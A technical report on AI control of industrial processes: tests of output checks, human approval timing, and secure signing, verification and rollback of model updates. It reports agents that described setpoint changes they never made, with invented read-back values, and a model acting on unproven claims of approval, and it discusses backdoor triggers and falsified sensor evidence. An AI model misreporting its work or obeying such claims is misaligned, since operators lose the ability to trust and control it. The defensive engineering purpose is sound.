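Google reported that energy savings grew from 12% at launch to around 30% after some months. These are the company's own figures, and Google did not report how often the local system refused an action. The announcement supports the claim that a cloud model can run industrial cooling when a local system checks its actions, but it doesn't show how much of the safety came from the check and how much from the model's outputs already being safe.

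Later projects applied the approach in other companies' buildings. In 2022 Google and DeepMind reported live experiments with a building-controls company at two commercial sites, where a learning controller saved about 9% of the energy at one and 13% at the other. They described satisfying the sites' operating constraints as one of the main difficulties. Jim Gao, who had led the data-centre work, co-founded Phaidra, which sells AI controllers for data-centre and industrial cooling. Each new customer has different equipment and limits, so the local constraints have to be rewritten for every site.

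## What tests of output checks have found

Four publications from August to November 2026 give better evidence of how well output checks work than Google's results do. Three report experiments, and the fourth describes rules that one of those experiments used. All four concern language models, which can propose many more kinds of action than the waterworks' forecaster can.

### Five checks on a simulated chemical plant

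In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) compared five ways of checking a language model's actions. They used a simulated plant that turns isopropanol into acetone in a reactor and purifies it in a distillation column. The plant has eight ordinary control loops, 22 alarms and 11 safety functions that the model cannot override. When a monitor detects a fault, the model proposes up to three operator commands, such as starting a standby pump or changing a setpoint. If the check rejects the proposal, the model receives the reason and can try again, up to four proposals in all.

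The faults included failed pumps, a stuck heater, a biased pressure sensor, a leaking drum and a loss of cooling. Ten scenarios had one fault, seven had two faults, and three had three faults. Without a model, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios.

The five checks were:

1. Executability: the command exists and its value is within the permitted range. The other four checks include this test.
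2. Second model: another call to the same language model reviews the proposal against written criteria.
3. Digital twin: a copy of the simulation runs the proposal for 30 minutes. The twin looks for a full recovery, or failing that, an improvement on doing nothing.
4. Fixed rules: the model fills in a record for each proposal. A program checks that the record is complete, cites evidence from a trusted log and names the relevant hazard, and that the model's authority and the plant's procedures allow the action.
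5. Fixed rules with projection: a proposal that passes the rules also goes through a 30-minute simulation. The check rejects it if the plant would cross a protective limit or lose much of its safety margin compared with doing nothing.

The table shows how many of the 20 scenarios still ended in a plant stop. In the first column of results, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the other columns, the model acted once per fault and again only after a new high-priority alarm or pump failure.

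| Check | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executability | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second model | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Fixed rules with projection | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The three middle columns add up to 20 or 21 stops for every check, so the choice of check hardly mattered there. This is probably because in seven scenarios, all involving lost condenser cooling or a leaking drum, almost every configuration failed. In the four with lost cooling, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that would have kept the plant within its limits, so the model could not have proposed one for a check to accept.

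Fixed rules nearly halved the stops for Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model, but apparently not by blocking bad actions. When a single pump failed, the model issued no command without the rules, but with them it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Filling in the record may have guided the model towards a useful command, so part of the benefit may not have come from the check itself.

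The benefit of blocking bad actions is clearest in the first column, where the model had more chances to do damage. In one run, the unchecked model responded to a leaking drum by lowering the drum's target level, which drained it faster. The plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without a model. With the digital twin, the model reduced the plant's feed instead, and the drum still held enough liquid when the leak ended.

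Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination of model, check and scenario only once, for 500 runs in total, so a difference of one or two stops may be due to chance. They did not measure how many harmful proposals each check admitted or how many useful ones it blocked. In a separate test of the fixed rules, they submitted a prepared bad proposal in each of the 20 scenarios, and the rules blocked 12. Of the blocked proposals, four tried to bypass a safety function, six requested emergency measures without the required evidence, and two skipped steps in a procedure. Missing eight out of 20 is a poor result, though the set is too small to give a reliable rate.

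### The rules behind the best result

The fixed rules come from *ADMITBench*, a white paper by Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026) that reports no model results. Two of its four authors, Vyas and Mercangöz, also worked on *OperAItor*, so *OperAItor* is not an independent test of the rules.

*ADMITBench* evaluates a model's proposed action separately from its diagnosis. A model may correctly identify a cooling failure but propose a step that exceeds its authority, or, when the cause is uncertain, it may correctly refer the decision to a supervisor. The rules therefore treat holding, verifying and escalating as proper actions, which a test of diagnosis alone would count as failures.

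An action that fails any gate gets no score. Actions that pass get a weighted score: 15% for evidence, 15% for understanding the hazard, 20% for admissibility, 30% for physical consequences and 20% for usefulness. Without the gates, an action that nobody had authorized could score zero for admissibility and still reach 80% overall. Buyers comparing products can ask whether high marks on other criteria can offset a failure like this in the published scores.

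Because the gates are ordinary code, the same record always gets the same verdict. This makes incidents easier to investigate, but a mistake in the rules will recur every time. Engineers must write a profile of each plant's hazards, procedures and limits. Misra and colleagues have written two, for a reactor and a distillation column, and plan a third for the Tennessee Eastman process, a widely used simulated plant. The third profile would show whether the method works for a larger plant without changes to the common code.

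### Commands that are safe only in some states

Opening a tank's inlet valve is reasonable when the tank is half full and dangerous when it is 96% full. Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026), in *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, built 15 pairs of cases like this, each with the same command in two plant states, one where the command is safe and one where it is unsafe. The commands are for a filling station, a mixing tank and a machine with a safety door.

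If a check receives only the command, its input is identical for both cases in a pair. Even with a better model, a check that always gives the same answer to the same input must get one case wrong, and one that answers randomly will get one wrong on average.

Taukoor and colleagues gave four language models 50 cases, 33 unsafe and 17 safe. They first supplied only the command, then added the plant's rules, and finally its current state. The error counts below follow from their published accuracy and denial rates.

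| Model | Command only: unsafe admitted / safe blocked | With rules and state: unsafe admitted / safe blocked | Pairs fully correct with state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 33 / 0 | 20 / 2 | 4 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 / 17 | 1 / 1 | 13 of 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 / 15 | 1 / 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 31 / 1 | 4 / 3 | 11 of 15 |

When given only the command, Mistral 7B allowed every case and Mistral Small blocked every case, so neither distinguished safe cases from unsafe ones. Mistral Small's accuracy was higher (66% versus 34%) only because two-thirds of the cases were unsafe.

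Adding the rules without the plant's state did not solve the problem, because Qwen 2.5 14B then gave no clear verdict in 37 of the 50 cases. Some replies mentioned the missing values, so some of the hesitation may have been justified, but the required format allowed only "allow" or "deny". An output check should also be able to report that it lacks the data to decide, and the PLC should treat that report as a rejection.

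Rules alone do help with fixed limits. In another set of commands, 35 had values outside the permitted range. Mistral 7B rejected eight of these without the rules and 32 with the rules. The rules also reduced the number of harmless commands that Mistral Small rejected from all 49 to 18.

The researchers also tested two models made to filter harmful text. Llama-Guard 3 missed 31 of the 35 out-of-range commands and all 28 that depended on an interlock, but flagged only two of the 49 harmless ones. Granite Guardian 3 missed eight out-of-range commands and 16 that depended on an interlock, but flagged 26 harmless ones. Neither model received the plant's rules or state, so even their correct flags cannot have been based on knowing, for example, whether a door was open.

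A conventional program that applied the rules to the plant's state got all 50 cases right. The same rules had defined the correct answers, so a perfect score was expected. The result shows that the supplied information was enough to determine the answers, and that a plant whose rules fit in a program does not need a language model to apply them. All the state values were complete and accurate, which a real plant cannot guarantee.

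### An agent on a real air-handling plant

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language models change setpoints on a working plant in Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. Every command had to pass through one program, which checked whether the run allowed that setpoint, whether the value was in range, whether a person had recently made a change, and whether the step and the total change were small enough. The program then wrote the value to the controller, read it back and logged the result.

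In 14 live runs, the agents sent 61 commands through this path, and the software refused 25. Of those, 15 named a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one changed a setpoint too much in a single step. Many of these refusals reflect trial and error rather than attempts to cause harm, because the agents had no advance information about which setpoint they could use. They requested the chilled-water setpoint 11 times, and the plant's documentation recommends adjusting that setpoint together with another one.

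The agents reached the target in 12 of the 14 runs, and every setpoint change went through the guarded path. But Joo and Kim introduced no faults and ran no comparison without the check, so nobody knows what the 25 refused commands would have done. Even if none of the runs caused harm, the true rate of harmful runs could be almost one in five at the 95% confidence level.

The agents' reports were unreliable. In at least four runs, they described setpoint changes they had never made. One agent issued no command for more than three hours while reporting five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. When it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. An owner should therefore reconstruct events from the log of the write path and never from the model's account.

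### Using a second model as the check

Across the five columns of the first table, the plant stopped 43 times with the executability check and 46 times with a second model reviewing proposals. In the repeated-decision runs, the second model approved some proposals that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped. Both were the same model, so whatever misled one could easily mislead the other.

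Vyas and Mercangöz did not measure how often the two made the same mistake, but a smaller experiment suggests a shared weakness is plausible. GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini both kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a drum that was already running empty, although the prompt included the drum's liquid level.

A reviewer is much less useful if it tends to make the same errors as the model it checks. Suppose a model proposes a harmful action once in every 100 decisions. A reviewer that misses 10% of these lets through one harmful action per 1,000 decisions. If it misses 60% because it reasons the same way as the model, it lets through six.

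A model from another developer may have different weaknesses. In the simulated nuclear plant described earlier, no recorded attack defeated all four models. But a second model does not help if neither has the plant's current state. CISA and its partners say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants. A second model can reasonably flag odd proposals for later review, while fixed rules determine what reaches the controller.

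### When the simulator is wrong

The digital twin in *OperAItor* was an exact copy of the simulated plant, and it started from the plant's true state even in scenarios where the pressure sensor gave false readings. No real twin has this advantage, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to what an owner should expect.

Even a simulation that predicted perfectly did not clearly improve the check. In the four columns without repeated decisions, the plant stopped 27 times when the check used fixed rules alone and 30 times when it also used the simulation. The difference may be due to chance, but it gives no reason to assume that a simulator improves every check.

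Some simulator errors matter less when a check compares two actions than when it tests one action against a limit. Suppose the village tank from the previous section is at 3.2 metres, and the simulator assumes an outflow of 40 cubic metres an hour when the real outflow is 25. For an inflow of 80, it predicts a level of 4.0 metres after an hour, but the true level would be 4.3. For an inflow of 60, it predicts 3.6 instead of 3.9. The simulator correctly predicts that the first action leads to a level 40 centimetres higher than the second, but it fails to predict that the first action breaks the limit.

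A check that forecasts only a short period ahead can also miss damage. In one *OperAItor* scenario, the unchecked model's changes emptied a drum almost four hours into the run, long after the original fault had ended. A 30-minute forecast made early in the run could not have covered that point, though repeated forecasts might have caught the decline later.

The waterworks can measure its simulator's error by comparing each hourly prediction with the actual level an hour later. If 99% of predictions over several months are within 8 centimetres of the actual level, the output check could keep at least that much extra distance from the limit. The record should include unusual days, because a simulator that is accurate in ordinary weather may fail during a burst main.

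### What blocking everything costs

A check that blocks every action lets no harmful ones through, but in *OperAItor* it would be equivalent to having no model, which resulted in 18 plant stops, compared with five in the best configurations. At an assumed $20,000 per stop, the 18 stops account for $360,000 of the roughly $399,000 lost compared with fault-free operation. Blocking was expensive because the plant was already heading for a shutdown, so a bad proposal could often do little additional harm.

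The waterworks is in the opposite position because its fallback rule keeps the town supplied. Suppose a bad setpoint costs 50,000 euros on average and a good one saves 2 euros of electricity. Blocking a proposal is then cheaper whenever its chance of being bad exceeds about 1 in 25,000. The waterworks can therefore use a strict check, while a plant that relies on the model to recover from faults has to accept more risk.

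Limits can also be too strict for the task. On the air-handling plant, agents had to raise the chamber temperature by 0.6 °C, but the limit on total change allowed a rise of only about 0.5 °C. Most runs still succeeded because the target band started at a rise of 0.3 °C. Engineers should calculate what a set of limits allows before they attribute a failure to the model.

### Deliberate attackers

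None of the experiments included an attacker who studied the check and adapted to it. The 20 prepared bad proposals in *OperAItor* did not change in response to rejections, and *ADMITBench* has no adversarial test set.

The nearest evidence comes from a test in which Taukoor and colleagues gave a language model ten commands that claimed approval without proof. The model, which translates requests into controller changes, proposed an action for all ten. It still did so when told to refuse unsafe requests, although the same instruction stopped 23 of the 30 out-of-range commands it had previously translated. A claim of approval should therefore be ignored unless another system confirms it.

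The fixed rules are vulnerable in a different way, because they rely on sensor readings. A proposal must cite evidence from a trusted log, but the log contains those readings, so an attacker who falsifies a sensor can create evidence for an unsafe action. Limits on the size and frequency of changes still apply, because they don't depend on that evidence.

The waterworks could test its own check by giving a security tester full control of the model server and a simulated tank. The tester would look for the most damaging sequence of setpoints that the check accepts, including sequences in which each step is harmless by itself. The tester should then repeat the test while also controlling the level gauge.

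### Approval by a person or by software

CISA and its partners want a human in the loop because operators know the context and can detect errors, and because taking part keeps them in practice. For advisory systems, they suggest putting recommendations through the plant's existing change process. Where AI rewrites control logic, they want points where a person can intervene.

According to Pakala and Diedrich, the draft of NE 178 called for efforts to automate the acceptance step without human interference. The published version also aims for a high degree of automation, but the Valve World Expo announcement does not explain how operators and software share the decision.

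The two positions are partly compatible. The draft lets a plant reject a request when no responsible person is on site, so the plant can require supervision without asking that person to approve every change. CISA wants to limit unsupervised control rather than ban it. The remaining dispute is whether a person who approves each request catches errors that the software misses. Approval adds a valuable independent check if they do, but mainly adds delay if people nearly always accept.

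Misra and colleagues define three levels of authority that could be assigned case by case. A model only advises at the lowest level, proposes limited changes for a person to approve at the next, and acts within fixed boundaries at the highest. A plant can lower the level when readings become doubtful, but model output that describes a situation as urgent can never raise it.

### How well people catch errors

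None of the 2026 experiments tested a human approver. CISA gives no figures for over-reliance, lost skills or the mental load of false alarms, and Misra and colleagues say these effects still need operator studies. Flight-simulator experiments showed decades ago that people may follow a usually reliable aid even when their instruments contradict it. Plant operators could well do the same, but it is hard to infer from pilots' behavior how often this would happen at a particular plant.

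Kersting and Benndorf (2026), in *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion*, describe an assistant for PLC programming that requires an engineer to confirm each deployment. They demonstrated it on a machine that sorts coloured discs and have not yet measured how well engineers catch mistakes. In their example, the engineer deploys a program after it compiles. A program that compiles can still make the machine do the wrong thing, so an approver also needs a simulation or a test on the equipment.

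In the air-handling runs, an operator who relied on the agent's messages would have approved further steps based on changes that never happened. The approval screen should therefore show the current setpoint and level directly from the PLC and keep the model's explanation separate.

CISA also tells owners to compare false alarms with the number of real problems. Suppose one in 1,000 of the waterworks' proposals is bad, and the output check flags 99% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones for review. In 1,000 proposals, or about ten days, the operator would see one real problem and 20 false alarms. If the check flagged good proposals as often as Granite Guardian 3 flagged harmless commands, it would interrupt the operator about 51 times a day, and the operator would probably stop reading the alarms.

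Reviewing every proposal is no better. At two minutes each, the 96 proposals a day for one tank take 3.2 hours to review, so an operator with twenty such tanks would need 64 hours a day.

The owner can measure how well operators catch bad proposals by occasionally inserting one that the software will block even if the operator approves it. An operator who catches 30 out of 30 could still have a true miss rate of about 10%. Staff should know that these tests take place, and managers should use the results to improve the screen rather than to punish people.

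### Speeds at which approval is feasible

A person can approve an action only if enough time remains after the system detects the problem, calculates a response and checks it. *OperAItor* paused the simulated plant during these calculations, which hid the delay. After the pump that returns liquid to the column failed, the plant stopped within 6.9 minutes. In a separate test, the monitor took two minutes to confirm this fault. GPT-5 nano with fixed rules took another 28 seconds on average, leaving a person about 4.4 minutes to approve the action. Mistral 7B with the digital twin averaged almost seven minutes per decision, so its answer would have arrived after the plant stopped.

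An operator is also busiest during those 4.4 minutes, because one fault can set off several alarms. There is little reason to require approval for starting a standby pump, since conventional logic can do it automatically without AI.

| Process | Time available | Is approval feasible? |
|---|---|---|
| Motor drive on a conveyor | 5 milliseconds | No |
| Machine settings on a production line | 1–2 seconds | No |
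| Failed reflux pump in *OperAItor* | About 4 minutes after detection and calculation | Only with an operator already at the screen |
| Failed product pump in *OperAItor* | 12 minutes before the stop, including detection and calculation | Yes, with a fast model and few other alarms |
| Waterworks tank | 15 minutes between proposals | Yes, for exceptions |
| Temperature in the air-handling plant's chamber | About an hour to reach the target | Yes |
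| Change to a PLC program | Hours or days | Yes, and the plant should require it |

For processes that react in seconds, people can approve limits in advance but not individual actions. The waterworks could have its output check accept ordinary setpoints and send the operator, for approval, any that are near a limit or unlike those of recent weeks. If nobody answers within ten minutes, the request should expire and the pump should keep its current setpoint until the usual timeout. An operator dealing with a burst main can then safely ignore the model.

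## Delivering updated models to the plant

An output check can stop dangerous setpoints but not mediocre ones, and both kinds come from the model package the plant installed last. The waterworks receives a new package a few times a year. Each package goes through eleven steps between the supplier's training machine and the pump, and each step stops a different attack or mistake.

| Step | Who does it | What they check | What it stops |
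|---|---|---|---|
| Build record | Supplier | Data, code and settings behind the weights | A model that nobody can trace to its data |
| Contents list | Supplier writes it, plant reads it | Every model, dataset and library in the package | Unnoticed components with known flaws |
| Signature | Two supplier employees | The files match the build record | Later changes, and packages from impostors |
| Transfer to the DMZ | DMZ server | Sender, file size, age of the version list | Oversized deliveries and withheld updates |
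| Verification | DMZ server, then the model server | Signature, hashes, version number | Tampering, and old versions sent again |
| Scanning | Plant's security staff | File types, embedded code, known vulnerabilities | Malware in the package |
| Offline test | Plant's engineers | Answers on recorded, held-back and faulty data | Wrong scaling, worse forecasts |
| Running beside the old model | Engineers and operators | Proposals from live data, without control | Faults in live connections and timing |
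| Pilot sites | Supplier and a few customers | Behaviour while in control | Defects that appear only at some sites |
| Full release | Plant manager | Results of every earlier step | Skipped steps |
| Rollback | Operator on shift | The old package still gives its recorded answers | A long outage after a bad release |

### The build record

The build record lists the dataset's hash, the version of the training code, the settings, and the people who ran the training. It should also list all checkpoints, which are intermediate copies of the weights from which training can resume after an interruption.

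Checkpoints need this protection because insiders have altered them. In the Open Source Security Foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026), Mihai Maruseac describes interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by altering their checkpoints. The jobs restarted from the altered checkpoints and produced less accurate models. Training software can detect such changes by recording a hash when it saves a checkpoint and comparing it before resuming.

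### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) is an inventory of the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in a widely used library, the owner can search the inventories instead of asking every supplier. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) extended the idea to AI in May with 50 minimum elements in seven clusters. For the waterworks, the entries might look like this:

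| Cluster | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata | Who wrote the list, when and with which tool, with the author's signature |
| System | Takes level, flow and demand, returns a pump-flow setpoint |
| Models | Forecaster version 7, its hash, and the earlier model it came from |
| Datasets | Three years of one-minute averages, their hash, origin and sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | Libraries and runtime software, with a link to a hardware list |
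| Security properties | Access controls, certifications, where to look up known flaws |
| Performance indicators | Robustness results, response time, uptime |

The G7 list is voluntary, and it adds to an ordinary SBOM without replacing it. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published with partner agencies in July, covers the ordinary SBOM. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials*, the CISA document replaces the American list of 2021 and applies to AI software too. WaterISAC has already shared the G7 document with the water sector in *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* (2026). In *Software bill of materials (SBOM) for artificial intelligence* (2026), ANSSI expects further changes as the technology develops.

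The G7 experts considered including an element that records how much an AI system decides by itself, but left it out. The waterworks should add it. A control engineer would want this entry more than most of the others, because the same forecasting model can either advise an operator or control a pump directly.

A software bill of materials (SBOM) can also be wrong. Sharif's draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force points out that the two common SBOM formats record a model's ancestry without cryptographic proof. A signature on the SBOM shows who vouched for that record, so the owner knows whom to blame if it is false, but the supplier could still have trained the model on something else. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group says an SBOM doesn't improve security enough unless owners connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners.

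### Files that can run code

Some model file formats can contain code as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, long the usual way to save PyTorch models, rebuilds objects by following instructions in the file, and those instructions can call other software. Opening an attacker's pickle file can therefore infect the model server before the model makes any forecasts. PyTorch has restricted these instructions by default since version 2.6, but older software and programs that turn off the restriction remain exposed.

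The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only arrays of numbers and a short description of them. ONNX, another common format, describes the model's calculations as a graph of standard operations. It is also a reasonable choice, as long as the plant rejects models with custom operations, which need extra code to run.

The waterworks can require safetensors for the weights and reject weights in any other format at the DMZ. The preprocessing software is still code, so staff need to scan it and compare its libraries with the SBOM. They should run the scanner on a machine that cannot reach the control network, since a malicious file may exploit the scanner.

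A scanner can find a program hidden beside a model's weights, but Maruseac says that nobody can determine from the weights themselves whether the model is malicious. His group therefore concentrates on recording who made the model and whether anyone has changed it since.

### Hashing and signing

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into 256 bits. Changing one weight changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The supplier calculates a hash for every file in the package and writes them into a list called a manifest. It then signs the manifest with a private key:

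signature = Sign(private key, manifest)

The plant uses the matching public key to verify the signature, then recalculates each file's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It should also reject any file that isn't listed in the manifest. Anyone may know the public key, because it can verify signatures but not create them.

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) standardizes this procedure for models. According to OpenSSF, the signature sits in a separate file, so the supplier doesn't have to repackage the model. The first stable software came out in April 2025, and version 1.1 added support for keys held in security hardware around October 2025. In July 2026, Maruseac expected version 1.2 soon. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its catalogue.

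Version 2 of OMS is meant to combine the signature with other signed statements, for example that a model reached a certain score or is a compressed copy of another model. The working group has not settled the format. One proposal puts each statement on its own line, but someone could then delete an unfavourable line without invalidating the others. Until version 2 is released, the waterworks can include the build record, the SBOM and the supplier's test results in the package as ordinary files, so one signature covers them all.

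The model server should verify the package again each time it loads the model, because someone could alter the files while they wait in the DMZ. Sharif notes that an encrypted connection protects the package only until the connection ends.

### Who holds the keys

Anyone who steals the supplier's private key can sign a package that passes every check above. The key should stay in a hardware device that signs without revealing it, away from the training machines. If each package requires signatures from two of three key holders, a thief can't sign one with a single stolen key, and the supplier can still sign if it loses one.

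Maruseac recommends Sigstore, which avoids long-lived keys. The signer logs in, receives a certificate that lasts a few minutes, and signs the model, and a public log records the event. This leaves no key to steal later, but it makes a stolen login more valuable. Sigstore is convenient for a company that publishes models to thousands of strangers. A waterworks with one supplier already knows whose key to expect and may not want its deliveries in a public log, so keys stored in hardware probably suit it better. OMS supports both methods, as well as private Sigstore installations.

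The plant also needs a trustworthy first copy of the public key. If the key arrives with the model, an impostor can supply both. The supplier's engineer could bring the key in person when installing the server, and plant staff could read the key's fingerprint back to the supplier by phone.

### Old versions sent again

A signature on a two-year-old package is still valid, so an attacker who wants the plant to run a model with a known flaw can deliver the old package again. The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification for update systems, divides signing among four roles to prevent this. Morphir, an open-source software project, builds on TUF 1.0.36, and its *Tool release metadata v1* recommends maximum lifetimes for what each role signs.

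| Role | What it signs | Where the key belongs | Longest lifetime at Morphir |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys that the plant may trust for all roles | Offline, with several holders | 366 days |
| Targets | Hashes and sizes of the approved files | Offline | 30 days |
| Snapshot | Version numbers of the current lists | Online is acceptable | 7 days |
| Timestamp | The hash of the latest snapshot | Online, signs automatically | 24 hours |

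The plant's software records the highest version number it has received and rejects any list with a lower one. An attacker may instead keep sending the current list after it has been replaced, so that staff never learn of a correction. TUF calls this an indefinite freeze attack. The timestamp exposes it, because the software detects within a day that no fresh statement has arrived.

The snapshot also prevents an attacker or a careless technician from combining genuine files from different versions. Suppose version 6 of the forecaster expresses flow as a fraction of 800 cubic metres an hour, and version 7 as a fraction of 1,000. Running version 7's weights with version 6's configuration would turn an intended setpoint of 400 cubic metres an hour into 320.

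These lifetimes suit a computer that is always online. At the waterworks, a package may spend two months in testing, and by then the list that came with it has expired. Under Morphir's rule for installed software, an expired list blocks new installations but doesn't stop the installed version from running. That rule is sensible here because stopping a working model just because a date has passed would do the plant more harm than good.

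For new installations, the DMZ server can check freshness on arrival, and the plant can add its own release signature after testing. The model server then requires both signatures and a release number higher than the last. Moran's older IETF draft on firmware for small devices requires a rising number for the same purpose. The plant can still return to an old model deliberately by giving it a new release number. For example, the server accepts version 6 re-released as release 12, but rejects the original release 9 if an attacker resends it.

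Verification software has bugs too. Vulners' *EUVD-2026-3672* describes a flaw in go-tuf, an implementation of TUF, that let a compromised or misconfigured repository turn off verification by setting the number of required signatures to zero. The flaw affected versions from 2.0.0 until 2.3.1 fixed it. The waterworks should test its verifier with packages that ought to fail, such as one with no signature, one with an altered byte and one with an old number.

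### A valid signature on a bad update

According to Google (2025), model signing is meant to show that an application uses exactly the model its developers created. If the developers created a bad model, its signature will still be valid.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a small configuration file through its normal channel. The file specified what suspicious behaviour CrowdStrike's software should look for. It crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks. According to CrowdStrike's root cause analysis of August 2024, the new file relied on a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20. Windows crashed when the software attempted to read the missing value.

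A bug in CrowdStrike's validation tool caused it to approve the file. Earlier tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st field, so the program never needed to read it. Customers could choose to run an older version of the main software for safety, but the configuration files went to everyone at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Many of the crashed computers could not start up properly to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

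New model weights can change every setpoint without changing a line of code, but like configuration files, they are easy to treat as data that needs less testing than a program. The waterworks should test the complete package on the software version that will run it, and should not give any file type a faster release process. CrowdStrike added staged delivery and gave customers more control over when configuration files arrive.

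### Testing before the model sees live data

Industrial designs have included secure delivery for some time. Qaddoori and Ali (2023), in *An Efficient Security Model for Industrial Internet of Things (IIoT) System*, retrain an attack detector on a powerful computer and send it to small devices, which authenticate the sender and check that the file is intact. Those checks do not show whether the new model is better than the old one. Tolay (2026) proposes a design for defending networks of small connected devices with AI, and considers local acceptance tests and a way to restore the previous model necessary before jointly trained updates affect a network. The paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, but the requirement seems sound.

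CISA recommends starting on infrastructure built for testing, where simple simulations allow quick repetition. More realistic trials follow, including a real controller connected to a simulated process, and only then does the system go into production. At the waterworks, engineers could run four tests in this order:

1. Recorded answers. The supplier sends 1,000 inputs with the outputs it obtained, and the plant's server must reproduce them almost exactly. This would catch the mismatch that turned 400 into 320.
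2. Held-back weeks. The new model forecasts demand for the trusted period that the supplier never trained on, and engineers compare its errors with the old model's.
3. Known faults. The engineers feed in a frozen gauge, a missing reading and a time stamp from yesterday. The package should refuse to make a proposal.
4. A simulated tank. The model controls it through the real output check for a simulated year, and the engineers count the rejections.

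In the second test, an average can hide a serious weakness in the new model. Suppose the model's error rises from 8% to 20% on ten public holidays a year. That adds only a third of a percentage point to its yearly average, and a small improvement on ordinary days would more than offset it. Engineers should set separate error limits for holidays, heatwaves and the worst single hour.

No test of this kind can rule out that someone has trained the model to misbehave only under rare, chosen conditions. If the trigger is a particular combination of level, flow and time of day, the engineers are unlikely to test it by chance. In that case, the output check has to limit the damage.

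The test network must have no path to the real plant, because a configuration mistake could otherwise let the test server send a test value of 700 to the real PLC.

Staff should try to reach the PLC, the historian and an outside website from the test server, and confirm that every attempt fails. Recording traffic at the boundary for a day can reveal connections they didn't think to test. They need to repeat both checks whenever someone changes the network. Unplugging the network cable is the most convincing way to isolate the server.

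### Running beside the old model

After the offline tests, the new model runs on live data, but its proposals go only to a log while the old model keeps control. Engineers often call this shadow mode. It shows whether data arrive on time, whether the server can handle the load, and how often the two models disagree.

At one proposal every quarter-hour, two weeks give 1,344 proposals. If none is bad, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,344 at 95% confidence, or one bad proposal every five days. This bound is too low because it assumes the proposals are independent, and consecutive ones resemble each other. Results from two weeks in March are also weak evidence of how the model will perform in August.

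Shadow mode also doesn't show how the tank level would change under the new model's control. Suppose demand is 300 cubic metres an hour overnight, and the old model pumps 400. After six hours the level has risen 1.2 metres. The new model would have pumped 340 cubic metres an hour and raised the level by only 0.48 metres, but its proposals are based on the level the old model produced. Shadow mode can therefore hide a tendency to let the tank run low, and the simulated tank in the fourth test is a better place to look for it.

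### How many pilot sites

The supplier can next give the new version control at a few sites. If a defect affects a share *p* of all sites and the supplier picks *n* of them at random, the chance of including at least one affected site is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a defect affects 10% of sites, a pilot at 10 sites has a 65% chance of revealing it, and a 95% chance requires 29 sites. If the defect affects 1% of sites, a 95% chance requires 299 sites.

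These figures assume that every affected site shows the defect during the pilot. If only half do, *p* falls from 10% to 5%, and the pilot needs 59 sites. The formula also assumes a large number of customers. If the supplier has 50, of which five are affected, 22 pilot sites are enough for a 95% chance of detecting the defect, but that is nearly half of its customers.

Suppliers tend to pilot updated models with cooperative, well-staffed customers, whose equipment is often newer than average. A defect that appears only with old level gauges could go undetected in any number of such pilots. It is better to pick varied sites, including at least one with old instruments, one with strongly seasonal demand and one with an unreliable connection.

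A small waterworks cannot pilot a new version across many sites, but it can ask the supplier how many plants already use the version, for how long, and how similar those plants are to its own, and then wait its turn. If the new version repairs a security flaw, waiting leaves the plant exposed, so the contract should allow a shorter wait for security fixes.

### Release and rollback

For the full release, the plant manager signs off on the test records, and staff install the package during a planned window with an experienced operator present. The old model then moves into shadow mode, where it takes almost no resources to run and provides a daily comparison with the new one.

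A rollback has to restore the whole package, since old weights with new preprocessing are the kind of mixture TUF is designed to prevent. The waterworks should keep the last two packages on site, with their recorded answers, so that a rollback doesn't depend on reaching the supplier at night. Staff should practise the rollback before the release. It must also work when the new software has crashed, as the CrowdStrike repairs showed. At the waterworks, the PLC runs on fallback control in the meantime, so staff don't have to hurry.

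The owner should decide in advance what triggers a rollback:

| Trigger | First response | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A file's hash differs from the manifest | Fallback control | Treat as a possible intrusion and rebuild the server |
| The output check rejects three proposals in a day | Fallback control | Restore the previous version and send the log to the supplier |
| The new version forecasts worse than the old one for a week | Restore the previous version | Examine the new training data |
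| Both versions become worse together | Keep the better one | Check the instruments, then retrain |

Restoring an old version rarely helps with the last of these, because its training data are even more out of date.

### A patch and a retrained model

Under IEC 62443-2-3, which covers patch management, the product supplier tests a patch and tells owners whether it is compatible. The owner then tests it locally, authorizes it and schedules the installation. The published version is a technical report from 2015. Belliardi lists its replacement, a technical specification, as still in progress in May 2026.

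This procedure works for a model package when the flaw is in one of its libraries, because the supplier can replace the library without changing the weights. The plant checks the model against the recorded answers again, since the new library may produce slightly different results, and can usually install the package within days.

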